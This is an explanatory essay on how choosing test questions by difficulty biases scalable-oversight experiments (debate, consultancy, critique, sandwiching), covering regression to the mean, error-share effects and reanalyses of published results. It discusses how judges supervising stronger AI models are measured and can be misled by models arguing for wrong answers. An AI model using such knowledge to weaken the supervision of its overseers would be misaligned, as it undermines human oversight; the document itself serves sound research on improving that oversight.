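# How choosing test questions by difficulty biases experiments on AI oversight

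## How oversight experiments choose their questions and what they try to measure

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than the people or programs supervising it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as supervision that stays reliable once models reach and pass roughly human-level performance. The difficulty starts in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Raters who cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one will unintentionally train the model to give answers that sound right.

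Researchers have proposed several remedies and test them in small experiments, most with the same basic design. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer to a question is right. A stronger model, called the overseen model, supplies an answer or argues for one. A protocol, which is a fixed procedure such as a debate, is meant to help the judge. The experimenter has an answer key and scores the judge with and without the protocol. If the judge gets 60% right alone and 72% right with the protocol, the protocol raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on those questions.

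The qualifier "on those questions" matters because the way experimenters select questions can make the same protocol look much better or much worse. They usually start with a large pool and filter it, for example by keeping only the questions that the judge got wrong at a first attempt.

### Debate, consultancy and critique

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human judges and, in its main condition, human debaters. The debaters could read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to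 accept a small penalty for another round. Judges ended up right 84% of the time.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. One adviser argues for one answer, the judge asks questions, and the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Judges scored 74%, whereas a judge who believed every adviser would have scored 50%. The design is deliberately harsh, to represent a worst case of training on human feedback. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to ordinary use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

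Ordinary models are not wrong exactly half the time, so some researchers also run open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have picked itself. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried both versions with AI models in all the roles. In open consultancy, the judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it had picked the wrong answer as when it had picked the right one.

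In critique, one strong model answers, the other looks for faults, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a version in which the critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and both models then gave further speeches. Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique accounted for most of the benefit.

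### Sandwiching and the unaided baseline

An oversight experiment needs a judge who can't reliably answer the questions alone and someone who knows the answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to get both, called sandwiching, which uses tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-experts and current models cannot do reliably. In one of her examples, non-clinicians try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on a lot of good and bad medical information. They can't consult doctors, who only evaluate the result at the end.

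Bowman and colleagues relaxed the sandwiching design by using a benchmark's answer key in place of the specialists, and later experiments have generally done the same. This saves money, but any error in the key becomes an error in the experiment. Sandwiching also already filters tasks in a way, since a task qualifies only if unaided judges do badly on it.

Measuring a judge's accuracy without help separates the effect of the help from what the judge already knew. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after seeing the debate, and human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Kenton and colleagues put each question directly to the judge model without involving another model. Michael and colleagues had little need for a separate measurement because judges could not guess the plot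 of a story they hadn't read. In 91% of sessions, the judge's initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

A baseline can also become outdated. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini, with and without an AI assistant, and measured unaided accuracy again in every wave of the study. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least sure, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in one wave to 74.1% in a later one, probably because the raters had practised. In that later wave, raters who saw everything the assistant produced scored 70.0%, significantly worse than raters working alone. Compared with the earlier baseline, the same 70.0% would have looked like a gain of almost three percentage points.

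### Why experimenters filter

There are good reasons to filter questions, and the most obvious is to leave room for a protocol to improve the judge's accuracy. If the unaided judge scores 95%, even a perfect protocol can add only five percentage points. A protocol that removed a third of the judge's errors would add 1.7 points, and an experiment would need roughly 2,250 judgments with the protocol and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. On questions where the judge scores 60%, removing a third of the errors adds 13 points, and about 190 judgments in each condition are enough.

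High starting accuracy also limits the possible gain in real experiments. When Carro and colleagues used the model GPT-5.2 as the judge, debate raised its accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%. The human judges gained about three times as many percentage points, but debate removed a smaller share of their initial errors, a net 28% compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where they tried to combine human and AI answers. The AI alone was right 98.3% of the time on one set of factual questions, so they dropped the set from that experiment.

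Collecting judgments also costs money. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid each of 192 participants £18.16 for a session of about an hour that yielded answers to four questions, or £4.54 a judgment. At that rate, the 2,250 judgments above would cost about £10,000 and the 190 would cost under £900. Debates between people are even slower. Michael and colleagues gathered 413 sessions from 19 participants between February and August 2023.

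Budgets like these lead researchers to favour the questions where they expect to learn most. Jain and colleagues recruited for 800 hours of rating to get one unaided pass over all 1,918 sentences, then compared nine forms of assistance on only the 611 with the lowest AI confidence. Xu and colleagues collected assisted answers on 191 of 1,586 questions. Model judges are cheaper, but Kenton and colleagues needed about five million model calls even though they sampled only 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

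The most serious reason for choosing hard questions is that people don't need a debate to check answers they can check themselves, and success on those questions may not carry over to the rest. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and unaided people. They suspect that part of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. That works well when the judge knows some of the answers, but it fails when the judge knows nothing and the model is wrong. Carro and colleagues therefore wrote their own questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people have never heard of. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the existing benchmarks, found most of them either saturated (models already score near the top) or unreliably labelled, and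 used the hardest checkable ones they could find.

### Four kinds of filter

What sets one filter apart from another is the filter reading, the answer or score on which it acts.

| Filter | Filter reading | Questions that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge failure | The judge's own unaided answer | Those the judge got wrong |
| Model correctness | The overseen model's answer, compared with the key | A set with a chosen share of right and wrong model answers |
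| Model disagreement | Answers from two or more models | Those on which the models differ |
| Human difficulty | Answers from people other than the judge | Those that most of these people got wrong, or found hard |

The most direct way to create headroom is to select questions by judge failure, which means running the judge once and discarding the questions it gets right. Carro and colleagues controlled a similar quantity less strictly, by arranging for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Recchia and colleagues provide the clearest example of selecting by model correctness. They gave every participant four questions and made sure that the model's own answer was right on exactly three.

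Selecting on the model's confidence, as Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did, is similar to selecting on its errors, because low confidence predicts error. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, selected questions by model disagreement. They put expert-level questions to two strong models and kept the 620 on which the models differed and one was right. They considered disagreements that arise naturally more realistic than ones the experimenter scripts by assigning sides. Michael and colleagues used reading questions chosen for human difficulty, which most people had missed when they had only 45 seconds with the story. They combined this filter with a second one, fixing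 model correctness in the consultancy sessions by making the adviser wrong half the time.

### The protocol effect, and how a filter can move it

Take a question *i*. Let aᵢ be the chance that the judge gets it right unaided, and bᵢ the chance with the protocol. (For human judges, these are the chances for a judge drawn at random from the group.) The protocol effect is the average of the difference over the target population, the questions about which the experiment is meant to support a conclusion:

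protocol effect = average of (bᵢ − aᵢ) over the target population

An experimenter who filters estimates an average over the survivors instead. Suppose that the pool represents the target population, and write sᵢ for the chance that question *i* survives the filter. In a large pool, the filtered average comes out as

filtered effect = Σ sᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ) / Σ sᵢ = protocol effect + Cov(sᵢ, bᵢ − aᵢ) / average of sᵢ

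where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the questions likelier to survive are also the ones on which the protocol helps more. If survival has nothing to do with how much the protocol helps, the covariance is zero and filtering does no harm.

A question's difficulty is usually related to how much the protocol helps the judge. In a hypothetical pool, half the questions are easy, and the protocol raises the judge's accuracy on them from 95% to 96%. The other half are hard, and it raises accuracy on them from 55% to 70%. The average effect over the pool is 8 points. If a filter keeps a tenth of the easy questions and nine tenths of the hard ones, the average effect rises to 13.6 points. The increase is not a measurement error, because 13.6 points is the true effect for the questions that remain.

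Results can differ widely between such groups of questions. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, all judges except the weakest did better with debate than unaided. On text questions where everyone had the same information, debate had little or no advantage. Jain and colleagues warn that the form of assistance that helps most on a whole dataset may not help most on a subset of it.

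Whether 13.6 is a mistake depends on the conclusion the experimenter wants to draw. If an organisation plans to send people only the cases on which its AI is unsure, the average over those cases is the right number. This defence works for filters that an overseer could apply in real use, such as low confidence or disagreement between models. It does not work for filters based on judge failure or model correctness, because applying them requires the answer key, and an overseer who had the key would not need a protocol. An overseer could apply only part of the filter that Jiang and colleagues used, because anyone can see that two models disagree but not that one of them is right.

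A filter can also change what a score means without making any question harder, for example by changing the error share, the fraction of questions the overseen model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the second gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The questions were chosen to be difficult, and the AI got 37.7% of them right, so the overall gain was 9.9 points. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the two gains had stayed the same, the overall gain would have been 16.2 points, even though people would have been no better at catching the AI's mistakes.

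The share of wrong answers also determines the score a judge would get by accepting the model's answer every time. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants' accuracy rose from 55% unaided to 71% after talking to a model. That is a sizable protocol effect, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. For a similar reason, Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 measures separately how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, then averages the two. When a quarter of the answers are wrong, a judge who accepts everything gets 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43 out of 1.

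The number of answers a judge chooses among can also change. On the questions that Jiang and colleagues kept, unaided judges choosing among all the listed answers averaged 19.6%. If two models each propose an answer and one of them is right, a judge who picks between the two at random scores 50%, a gain of about 30 points without understanding any of the arguments.

Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect, because they limit how high a judge can score. Michael and colleagues asked debaters after each session whether the official answer was correct, and estimated from the replies that even an ideal judge would score only about 92.5%. A filter that keeps the questions judges fail makes wrong keys more common, because a judge who correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked wrong, and the question stays in.

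The remaining source of error is noise in the filter reading. A single answer is a poor measure of aᵢ because judges guess, lose concentration or, if they are models, sample a different response the next time. If a judge who knows nothing answers 200 two-option questions and the experimenter keeps only the wrong answers, roughly 100 questions remain, with a recorded score of 0%. If the judge then sees a debate that teaches it nothing and answers those questions again, it will get about 50 right. An experimenter who uses the filter reading as the baseline will report a gain of about 50 percentage points. A fresh baseline, measured on the same remaining questions in runs not used for filtering, would also be about 50%, so the experimenter would find no gain.

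## Regression to the mean when questions are kept because the judge failed them

On most questions, a judge has some chance of success between 0 and 100%, so a wrong answer reflects both the difficulty of the question and the judge's luck on that attempt. If an experimenter keeps only the questions the judge got wrong, those questions will still be difficult on a second attempt, but the judge's bad luck won't necessarily repeat. The judge will therefore tend to do better on them the next time, even without help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

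### Galton's tall parents

Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, and averaged the heights of each couple. For both tall and short couples, the children were on average only two-thirds as far from the typical height of 68¼ inches as their parents were. A couple three inches taller than typical could expect children about two inches taller than typical.

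Regression to the mean is a statistical effect that does not depend on genetics, as Stephen Senn (2011) explains in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, it occurs when two paired measures do not correlate perfectly. If someone picks cases because one measure is extreme, the other will on average be less extreme. Galton attributed the regression he saw in children's heights to ancestry, because a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who are average as a group. But his own table also showed that men three inches taller than typical had parents who were, on average, only one inch taller, and ancestry can't explain that because height does not pass from children to parents.

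In a simulation by Senn, 1,000 people have their blood pressure taken twice with no treatment in between, and the average is about 90 both times. On the first occasion, 285 of them reach 95, a common threshold for high blood pressure. A doctor who calls back only those 285 finds that their average has fallen by more than two points. Other people went from normal to high in the meantime, but the doctor never sees them. Keeping only the questions that a judge failed likewise leaves out those that the judge got right the first time and would have got wrong the second.

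### How far the score rebounds

The size of the rebound depends on how much the judge's chance of success, aᵢ, varies from question to question. A convenient assumption is that aᵢ follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α+β), and for a given average, aᵢ varies less between questions when α+β is larger.

The height of the Beta curve at a chance of success *a* is proportional to a^(α−1) × (1−a)^(β−1). A judge with that chance gets *k* answers right in *n* attempts with a probability proportional to a^k × (1−a)^(n−k). By Bayes' rule, the product of the two describes the questions with that record. The exponents simply add up, so the result is another Beta distribution, with parameters α+k and β+n−k. Its average is the expected score on the next attempt:

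expected next score = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

The formula treats the pool as if the judge had already given α right answers and β wrong ones before the first run. For example, Beta(2,2) is a symmetrical distribution with a single peak, and it implies that the judge averages 50%.

| Filter | Share of the pool that survives | Score in the filter runs | Expected score on the next unaided run |
|---|---|---|---|
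| Failed once | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Failed three times out of three | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Failed ten times out of ten | 3.8% | 0% | 14% |

Requiring more failures before keeping a question shrinks the rebound but leaves fewer questions. An experimenter would have to start with about 5,200 questions to end up with 200 that the judge failed ten times out of ten. That would take about 13,000 unaided judgments, even if the experimenter dropped each question as soon as the judge answered it correctly.

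The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the filter reading and the pool average:

expected next score = w × k/n + (1 − w) × α/(α+β), where w = n/(n+α+β)

With one filter run and Beta(2,2), *w* is one-fifth, so the judge's expected accuracy on the kept questions in a new run is only a fifth as far from the pool average as it was in the filter run. Galton found a weaker regression in height, with children on average two-thirds as far from the mean as their parents.

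For a single filter run, the Beta assumption isn't even necessary. A question survives with probability 1−a, so the average chance of success among the survivors is

E[a(1−a)] / E[1−a] = m − V/(1−m)

where E means the average over the pool, *m* is the average of *a*, and *V* is its variance. If all the questions are equally hard, *V* is zero and the score returns all the way to *m*, because the filter has selected nothing but bad luck. If the judge always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, the formula gives zero and there is no rebound. An experimenter can find out where a pool lies between these extremes by running the judge twice on a sample of it.

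Regression to the mean is worse when the judge guesses. In a Beta(2,2) pool, the judge is right less than half the time on half of the questions, which on two-option questions requires a misconception. A judge with no misconceptions, who knows half the answers and guesses the rest at random, will average 50% when retested on the surviving questions, however many failures the filter requires. Even requiring ten failures in ten attempts, which would keep only about one question in 2,000, would not lower that average.

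### Three ways to set the baseline

Suppose a protocol truly raises accuracy on the once-failed questions from 40% to 50%. The reported effect depends on which runs the experimenter uses as the baseline.

| Baseline | Score without the protocol | Score with the protocol | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter run | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| The filter run averaged with four new runs | 32% | 50% | 18 points |
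| New runs only | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The rebound makes up four-fifths of the effect measured against the filter run. Combining the filter run with later runs only reduces this error. A fresh baseline of new unaided runs removes it, because luck in those runs and in the protocol runs is unrelated to how the questions were chosen. With human judges, the fresh answers should come from other members of the same group, since people remember questions they have seen.

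The fresh baseline gives an unbiased estimate of the effect for the surviving questions, but not for the whole pool. It also often shows that these questions are easier than the experimenter wanted. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of how to audit self-improving language models, selected problems by how often a model solved them in 8 runs, then measured each one again in 128 new runs and used only the new runs as the baseline. The average solve rate moved from 0.522 to 0.552, and fewer problems than planned fell in the intended range of difficulty. The shortfall reduced the study's statistical power somewhat but could not create a false gain. Trials of pain treatments have the same problem when patients join during a flare-up, and *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests measuring pain several times before treatment starts.

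A third flawed design compares two protocols but filters the questions by the results of only one. Suppose judges answer the whole pool once after debate and once after consultancy, and the experimenter then drops as too easy every question they got right after consultancy. If each question's chance of a correct answer is the same under both protocols, and these chances follow a Beta(2,2) distribution across the pool, consultancy will score 0% on the remaining questions and debate 40%. Running both protocols again on those questions would give 40% each. *Regressive research* describes a similar problem in psychology, where experimenters select participants after the fact by a noisy test of awareness and then interpret their scores on another task.

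Selecting on success has the opposite effect and inflates the winners' scores. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports on attempts to improve a model's harness, the software that surrounds it, by testing two candidate versions in each round and keeping the better one. Three of the winners scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they were selected, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when they were measured again. Later versions that were just as good would have looked worse if compared with the original scores, so the experimenters remeasured every winner before judging the next candidate.

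### Model judges that always give the same answer

Experimenters often run a model judge at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt gets the same or nearly the same answer. If the judge fails a question and is asked it again in the same words, it fails again, so its score seems not to rebound.

The regression returns as soon as the prompt changes, and a protocol always changes the prompt. A model that narrowly prefers the wrong option may switch if someone reorders the options, rewords the question or adds a page of text. For such a judge, aᵢ is the share of equally reasonable prompts on which it would be right. The filter run samples one of those prompts, and adding a debate transcript samples another, even if the arguments in it are worthless. The fresh baseline is now misleading too, because it repeats the filter's prompt.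 On a Beta(2,2) pool, it would stay at 0% while a useless debate raised the judge's accuracy to 40%.

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 judged debates at temperature 0 and changed 17 of 190 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. If an experimenter had kept only the 28 judgments that were wrong at first, accuracy would have risen from 0% to 18%, and debate would have appeared to help the judge even though it lowered accuracy overall. Some of the five corrections may have come from good arguments, but the filter would still mislead because it removes every answer that could change from right to wrong.

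Three smaller open-source judges, which were not run at temperature 0, also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 had no reliable bias toward either order, but its answers still changed in both directions.

A better baseline for a model judge averages its results over several harmless variations of the unaided prompt. A placebo transcript that is as long as the real one but contains nothing relevant to the question is better still, because any gain over it must come from the content of the debate.

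### The ImageNet-v2 puzzle

The best-measured case of this bias comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs long used to test vision models. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, to check whether models had just adapted to the old one. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, even though the researchers had tried to make the two equally hard.

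They had matched the sets by selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that a photograph fits its label. They collected candidates from Flickr, showed most of them to ten workers each, and picked photographs so that each category had the same distribution of selection frequencies as in ImageNet. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had scored between 0.6 and 0.8, 40% of the new ones did too.

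Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in those ten-person readings. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality screen, while the Flickr candidates had not and were probably worse on average. When a photograph from each source had a reading of 75%, chance was therefore more likely to have raised the Flickr photograph's reading and lowered the ImageNet photograph's. They compare this kind of matching to pairing fair coins with coins that always land heads, based on ten flips of each. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times, and only more flips can distinguish them from the rigged ones.

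They also worked out a simple model. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow Beta(α, β) among the Flickr candidates and Beta(α+1, β) in ImageNet. If *n* workers rate each photograph, the matched set follows a mixture of the two:

n/(n+α+β) × Beta(α+1, β) + (α+β)/(n+α+β) × Beta(α, β)

The first part is the distribution the experimenter wanted, and the second is the unfiltered pool. The weights are the same as in the formula for test questions. With α and β both 2 and ten workers per photograph, the matched set behaves as if 29% of it came from the unfiltered pool. Forty workers would reduce that share to 9%, but no finite number would reduce it to zero.

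To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed all of ImageNet-v2 and part of ImageNet to new workers, 40 per photograph, with the two sets mixed in the same grids. In the original readings, ImageNet-v2 had averaged 73% and ImageNet 71%. In the new ones, ImageNet-v2 averaged 80.7% and ImageNet 85.2%, so ImageNet-v2 went from two points ahead to four and a half behind. Both averages rose, probably because the new workers were better paid and had passed a reliability screen, but that should have affected both sets about equally.

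Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would score on ImageNet-v2 if its photographs had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Reweighting by the 40-worker readings reduced the gap in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty workers still leave some noise, so the researchers corrected for the remainder in two ways. The first, the jackknife, leaves out one worker at a time and estimates the remaining bias from how the result changes. It reduced the gap to 4.6 points. The second fits a curve to the true frequencies that could have produced the noisy readings, and it reduced the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. By the second estimate, about 70% of the original drop came from the way the photographs were selected.

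Because the new workers differed from the original ones, Engstrom and colleagues looked for the same bias in the original data and found it three ways. Matching with five of the original workers per photograph instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14. When they matched with five workers and checked the result with workers not used in the matching, the new set's average selection frequency fell from 71% to 69%. When they removed the worst Flickr candidates before matching, models scored about three points higher on the resulting set, although its measured average selection frequency had barely changed.

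The original data were too sparse to estimate a corrected gap from them alone, so the 3.6-point figure depends on the new readings and the fitted curves. The true remaining gap may be even smaller, because the model does not adjust for some workers tending to tick more boxes than others.

Oversight experiments have the same problem when they match questions on a pilot run. An experimenter might match two sets of questions from different sources on unaided accuracy, then give one set to debate judges and the other to consultancy judges. If one source is harder overall, its set will still be harder in the experiment, and the protocol tested on it will look worse.

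### Debate against consultancy with human judges

Carro and colleagues did not select questions by failure, but their main result with human judges compares first answers with second ones, so it raises the same issue. Each judge first chose between two general statements about a topic, for example whether or not humans have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two more specific claims, once before the debate or consultancy and once after, and these two answers were scored. Carro and colleagues removed some responses at random to balance the general beliefs. The removal did not depend on the scored answers, so it would not cause a rebound by itself.

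In the debate group, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) were right at first and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. In the consultancy group, 41 of 80 (51.25%) were right at first and 39 (48.75%) afterwards. When each group was tested separately, the change was significant for debate (p = .028) but not for consultancy (p = 1.0), and Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

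Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, warn against this kind of inference. Suppose two treatments work equally well and each has an even chance of reaching significance. Half the time only one will, and the researcher will report a difference that does not exist. Bland and Altman recommend comparing the groups directly, and Senn gives the same advice about scores at the end of a trial.

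In a direct comparison of final scores, the debate judges were 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy judges. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +24 points, so the final scores alone do not establish that debate did better than consultancy.

The debate group also started unusually low, at 41.3%, while the study's other four groups of human judges all started between 50.5% and 52.0%. In a group of 92, luck alone would commonly move the starting score by about five points, and this group was about ten points below the rest. How much of that shortfall would have disappeared without help depends on how firmly the judges held their first answers. If they would all have repeated those answers, none of it would have disappeared. If the shortfall came entirely from unlucky guessing, all of it would have, which would account for ten of the 16.3 points the group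 gained. The judges' average confidence was 58 out of 100, which suggests that many of them were close to guessing.

The consultancy group gives a less extreme estimate. Of its 41 judges who started with the right answer, 23 kept it, and of the 39 who started with the wrong answer, 16 switched to the right one. If judges in the debate group had changed their answers at those rates, their accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to about 47%. That is a gain of about six points, even though consultancy lowered accuracy in its own group. About ten points of the debate group's gain would then be left to attribute to debate.

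Two other groups in the study support a figure of that size. Both had ordinary starting scores and read the same kind of debate before going on to a group discussion. One group rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%. The three groups together contain 324 judges, whose score rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these judges, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a split that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The debates did improve people's answers, but by about ten points rather than 16.

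The results by initial belief should also be compared across groups at the finish. Debate finished 10 points ahead of consultancy among judges who held the false general belief and 12 points ahead among those who held the true one, though neither difference is statistically reliable. Within the debate group, accuracy rose by 24 points among judges with the false belief (from 20.0% to 44.4%) and by 9 points among those with the true one (from 61.7% to 70.2%). These gains are weak evidence that debate mainly helps people who start out misinformed, because the 20.0% was again the lowest start of any group. Judges with the false belief in the other four groups started between 30.0% and 37.5%.

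Some of the asymmetry may still be real. In the two groups that went on to discussion, judges with the false belief gained 12 points from the debate, while the others gained between four and five. Carro and colleagues treat the pattern as descriptive and point out that judges with lower scores have more room to improve.

The consultancy group controls for answering twice, spending three rounds with text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and having time to think again. If any of these were enough to raise accuracy, the consultancy judges' scores should have gone up. But the group didn't start at 41%, so it can't show what would have happened to one that did. It also isn't equivalent to a group that received no help, because judges who simply believed the consultant would end up near 50% from any starting point. Pay differed between the groups, averaging £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy,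 which may have attracted different people or different amounts of effort.

The experimenter could measure the rebound itself by adding a third group that answers twice with unrelated reading in between. The experimenter could also largely remove the difference in starting points by taking everyone's first answer before assigning protocols, then splitting those who were right and those who were wrong evenly between the two protocols.

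Suppose the experimenters had filtered the same data on judge failure, keeping only the judges whose first answer was wrong. The judges' accuracy would have risen from 0% to 35% after a debate and from 0% to 41% after a consultancy, so consultancy would have come out slightly ahead. Debate's advantage came entirely from the judges who started right, all of whom the filter would have excluded. Among them, 34 of 38 kept the right answer after a debate, compared with 23 of 41 after a consultancy.

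## Fixing how often the overseen model is wrong

Some experimenters select questions by the overseen model's answers instead of the judge's. They run the model on the question pool, compare its answers with the answer key, and build a test set in which a chosen fraction of the model's answers, called the error share, is wrong. The error share matters because judges are rarely equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A trusting judge accepts nearly every right answer but also many wrong ones, while a suspicious judge rejects more wrong answers but also some right ones.

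If *e* is the error share, the judge's accuracy is a weighted average of two rates:

accuracy = (1 − e) × (share of right answers accepted) + e × (share of wrong answers rejected)

The formula applies to yes-or-no verdicts on a model's answer and to two-option questions, where rejecting the model's wrong answer means picking the right one.

In a hypothetical comparison, judges using Protocol A accept 95% of right answers and reject 40% of wrong ones. Judges using Protocol B accept 80% of right answers and reject 75% of wrong ones.

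| Error share | Accuracy under Protocol A | Accuracy under Protocol B | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 79.5% | 90% |

Protocol B leads by ten points when 50% of the answers are wrong and trails by ten when 10% are, although the judges behave identically in both cases. The protocols tie when 30% are wrong, because Protocol A's 15-point advantage on right answers, weighted by 70%, and Protocol B's 35-point advantage on wrong answers, weighted by 30%, both come to 10.5 points.

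The protocol's effect also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose an unaided judge gets 60% of two-option questions right, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. Protocol A then raises the judge's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points if half of the model's answers are wrong, and by 29.5 points if a tenth are wrong.

Choosing the error share doesn't have to mislead readers. If the experimenter draws at random from the questions the model got right and from those it got wrong, the overseer's accuracy on each group stays the same as in the pool. Readers can then work out the overall accuracy for any other error share, as long as the paper reports the accuracy on each group and not only the overall figure.

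This calculation assumes that judges would behave the same way at the new error share, but they might not. A judge who expects three in four answers to be right starts with three-to-one odds in favour of each answer, so should reject one only on evidence at least three times as likely to appear if the answer is wrong as if it is right. A judge who expects half the answers to be wrong should reject one on any evidence that is more likely to appear if the answer is wrong. Judges who know or can guess the error share should therefore reject more answers, both right and wrong, as it rises.

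### What deference would score

A judge who accepts every answer has an accuracy of 1 − e. In the example above, this deference beats Protocol A when the error share is below about 11%, and Protocol B when it is below about 21%. As the overseen model improves, it becomes harder for any protocol to beat deference on accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether a protocol outperforms deferring to the model. If it doesn't, an organisation that cares only about the number of correct decisions could save money by trusting the model.

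However, deference involves no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) show this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat any real protocol with a weak judge, even though its judge would never catch a mistake. They conclude that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of a protocol.

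Which view is more useful depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. Judges who always defer to the model accept all 100. Under Protocol B, judges catch 75 of them but also reject 180 right answers. Protocol B is worth using if accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one, even though its accuracy is about ten points lower than that of deference.

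### Three right answers in every four

Recchia and colleagues fixed the share of wrong answers at one in four in their first study. They tried GPT-3.5 on questions from various fields and chose four fields in which it was right about 75% of the time: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They assembled 48 two-option questions from each field, 36 of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Each of the 192 participants got one question from each field, and GPT-3.5 had answered exactly one of the four wrong. That question came first, second, third or last about equally often. Participants knew only that the assistant was right most of the time.

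They first answered alone, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and answered again. Their final accuracy was 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always deferring to the model (p = .007).

Participants did much worse on questions the model had answered wrongly. They ended up right in 72 of those 192 cases, or 37.5%. Their overall score was 71%, so they must have been right in about 82% of the other 576. If those rates held at other error shares, participants would have scored higher than by always deferring to the model once it was wrong on more than about 32% of questions. With half the model's answers wrong, they would have scored about 60%, against 50% for deference. An experimenter who had chosen that error share could have reported that people improve on the model they are checking.

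Even 37.5% overstates how well people caught the model's mistakes. The researchers had recorded the model's earlier answers by asking for a single letter, and the model may answer differently when asked again in conversation. Its answers therefore regress to the mean, as a judge's do. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the correct answer during the experiment and did not openly contradict itself later, so a participant who believed everything it said would have been right.

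The researchers also read the other 52 conversations. Four participants seemed to have entered the opposite of the answer they intended, one had looked the answer up elsewhere, one already knew it, and six had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Without the 20 cases in which the model had changed its answer, 172 remain. Participants were right in 52 of these (30%) and clearly reached the right answer through the conversation in 40 (23%).

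These corrections are rough because the model may also have supported the right answer in some conversations where the participant still went on to choose the wrong one. It could also have switched from right to wrong on the other 576 questions, where a participant who resisted it would get no credit for catching a mistake. An experimenter can avoid the problem by recording which answer the model supports in each session and calculating both rates from those records.

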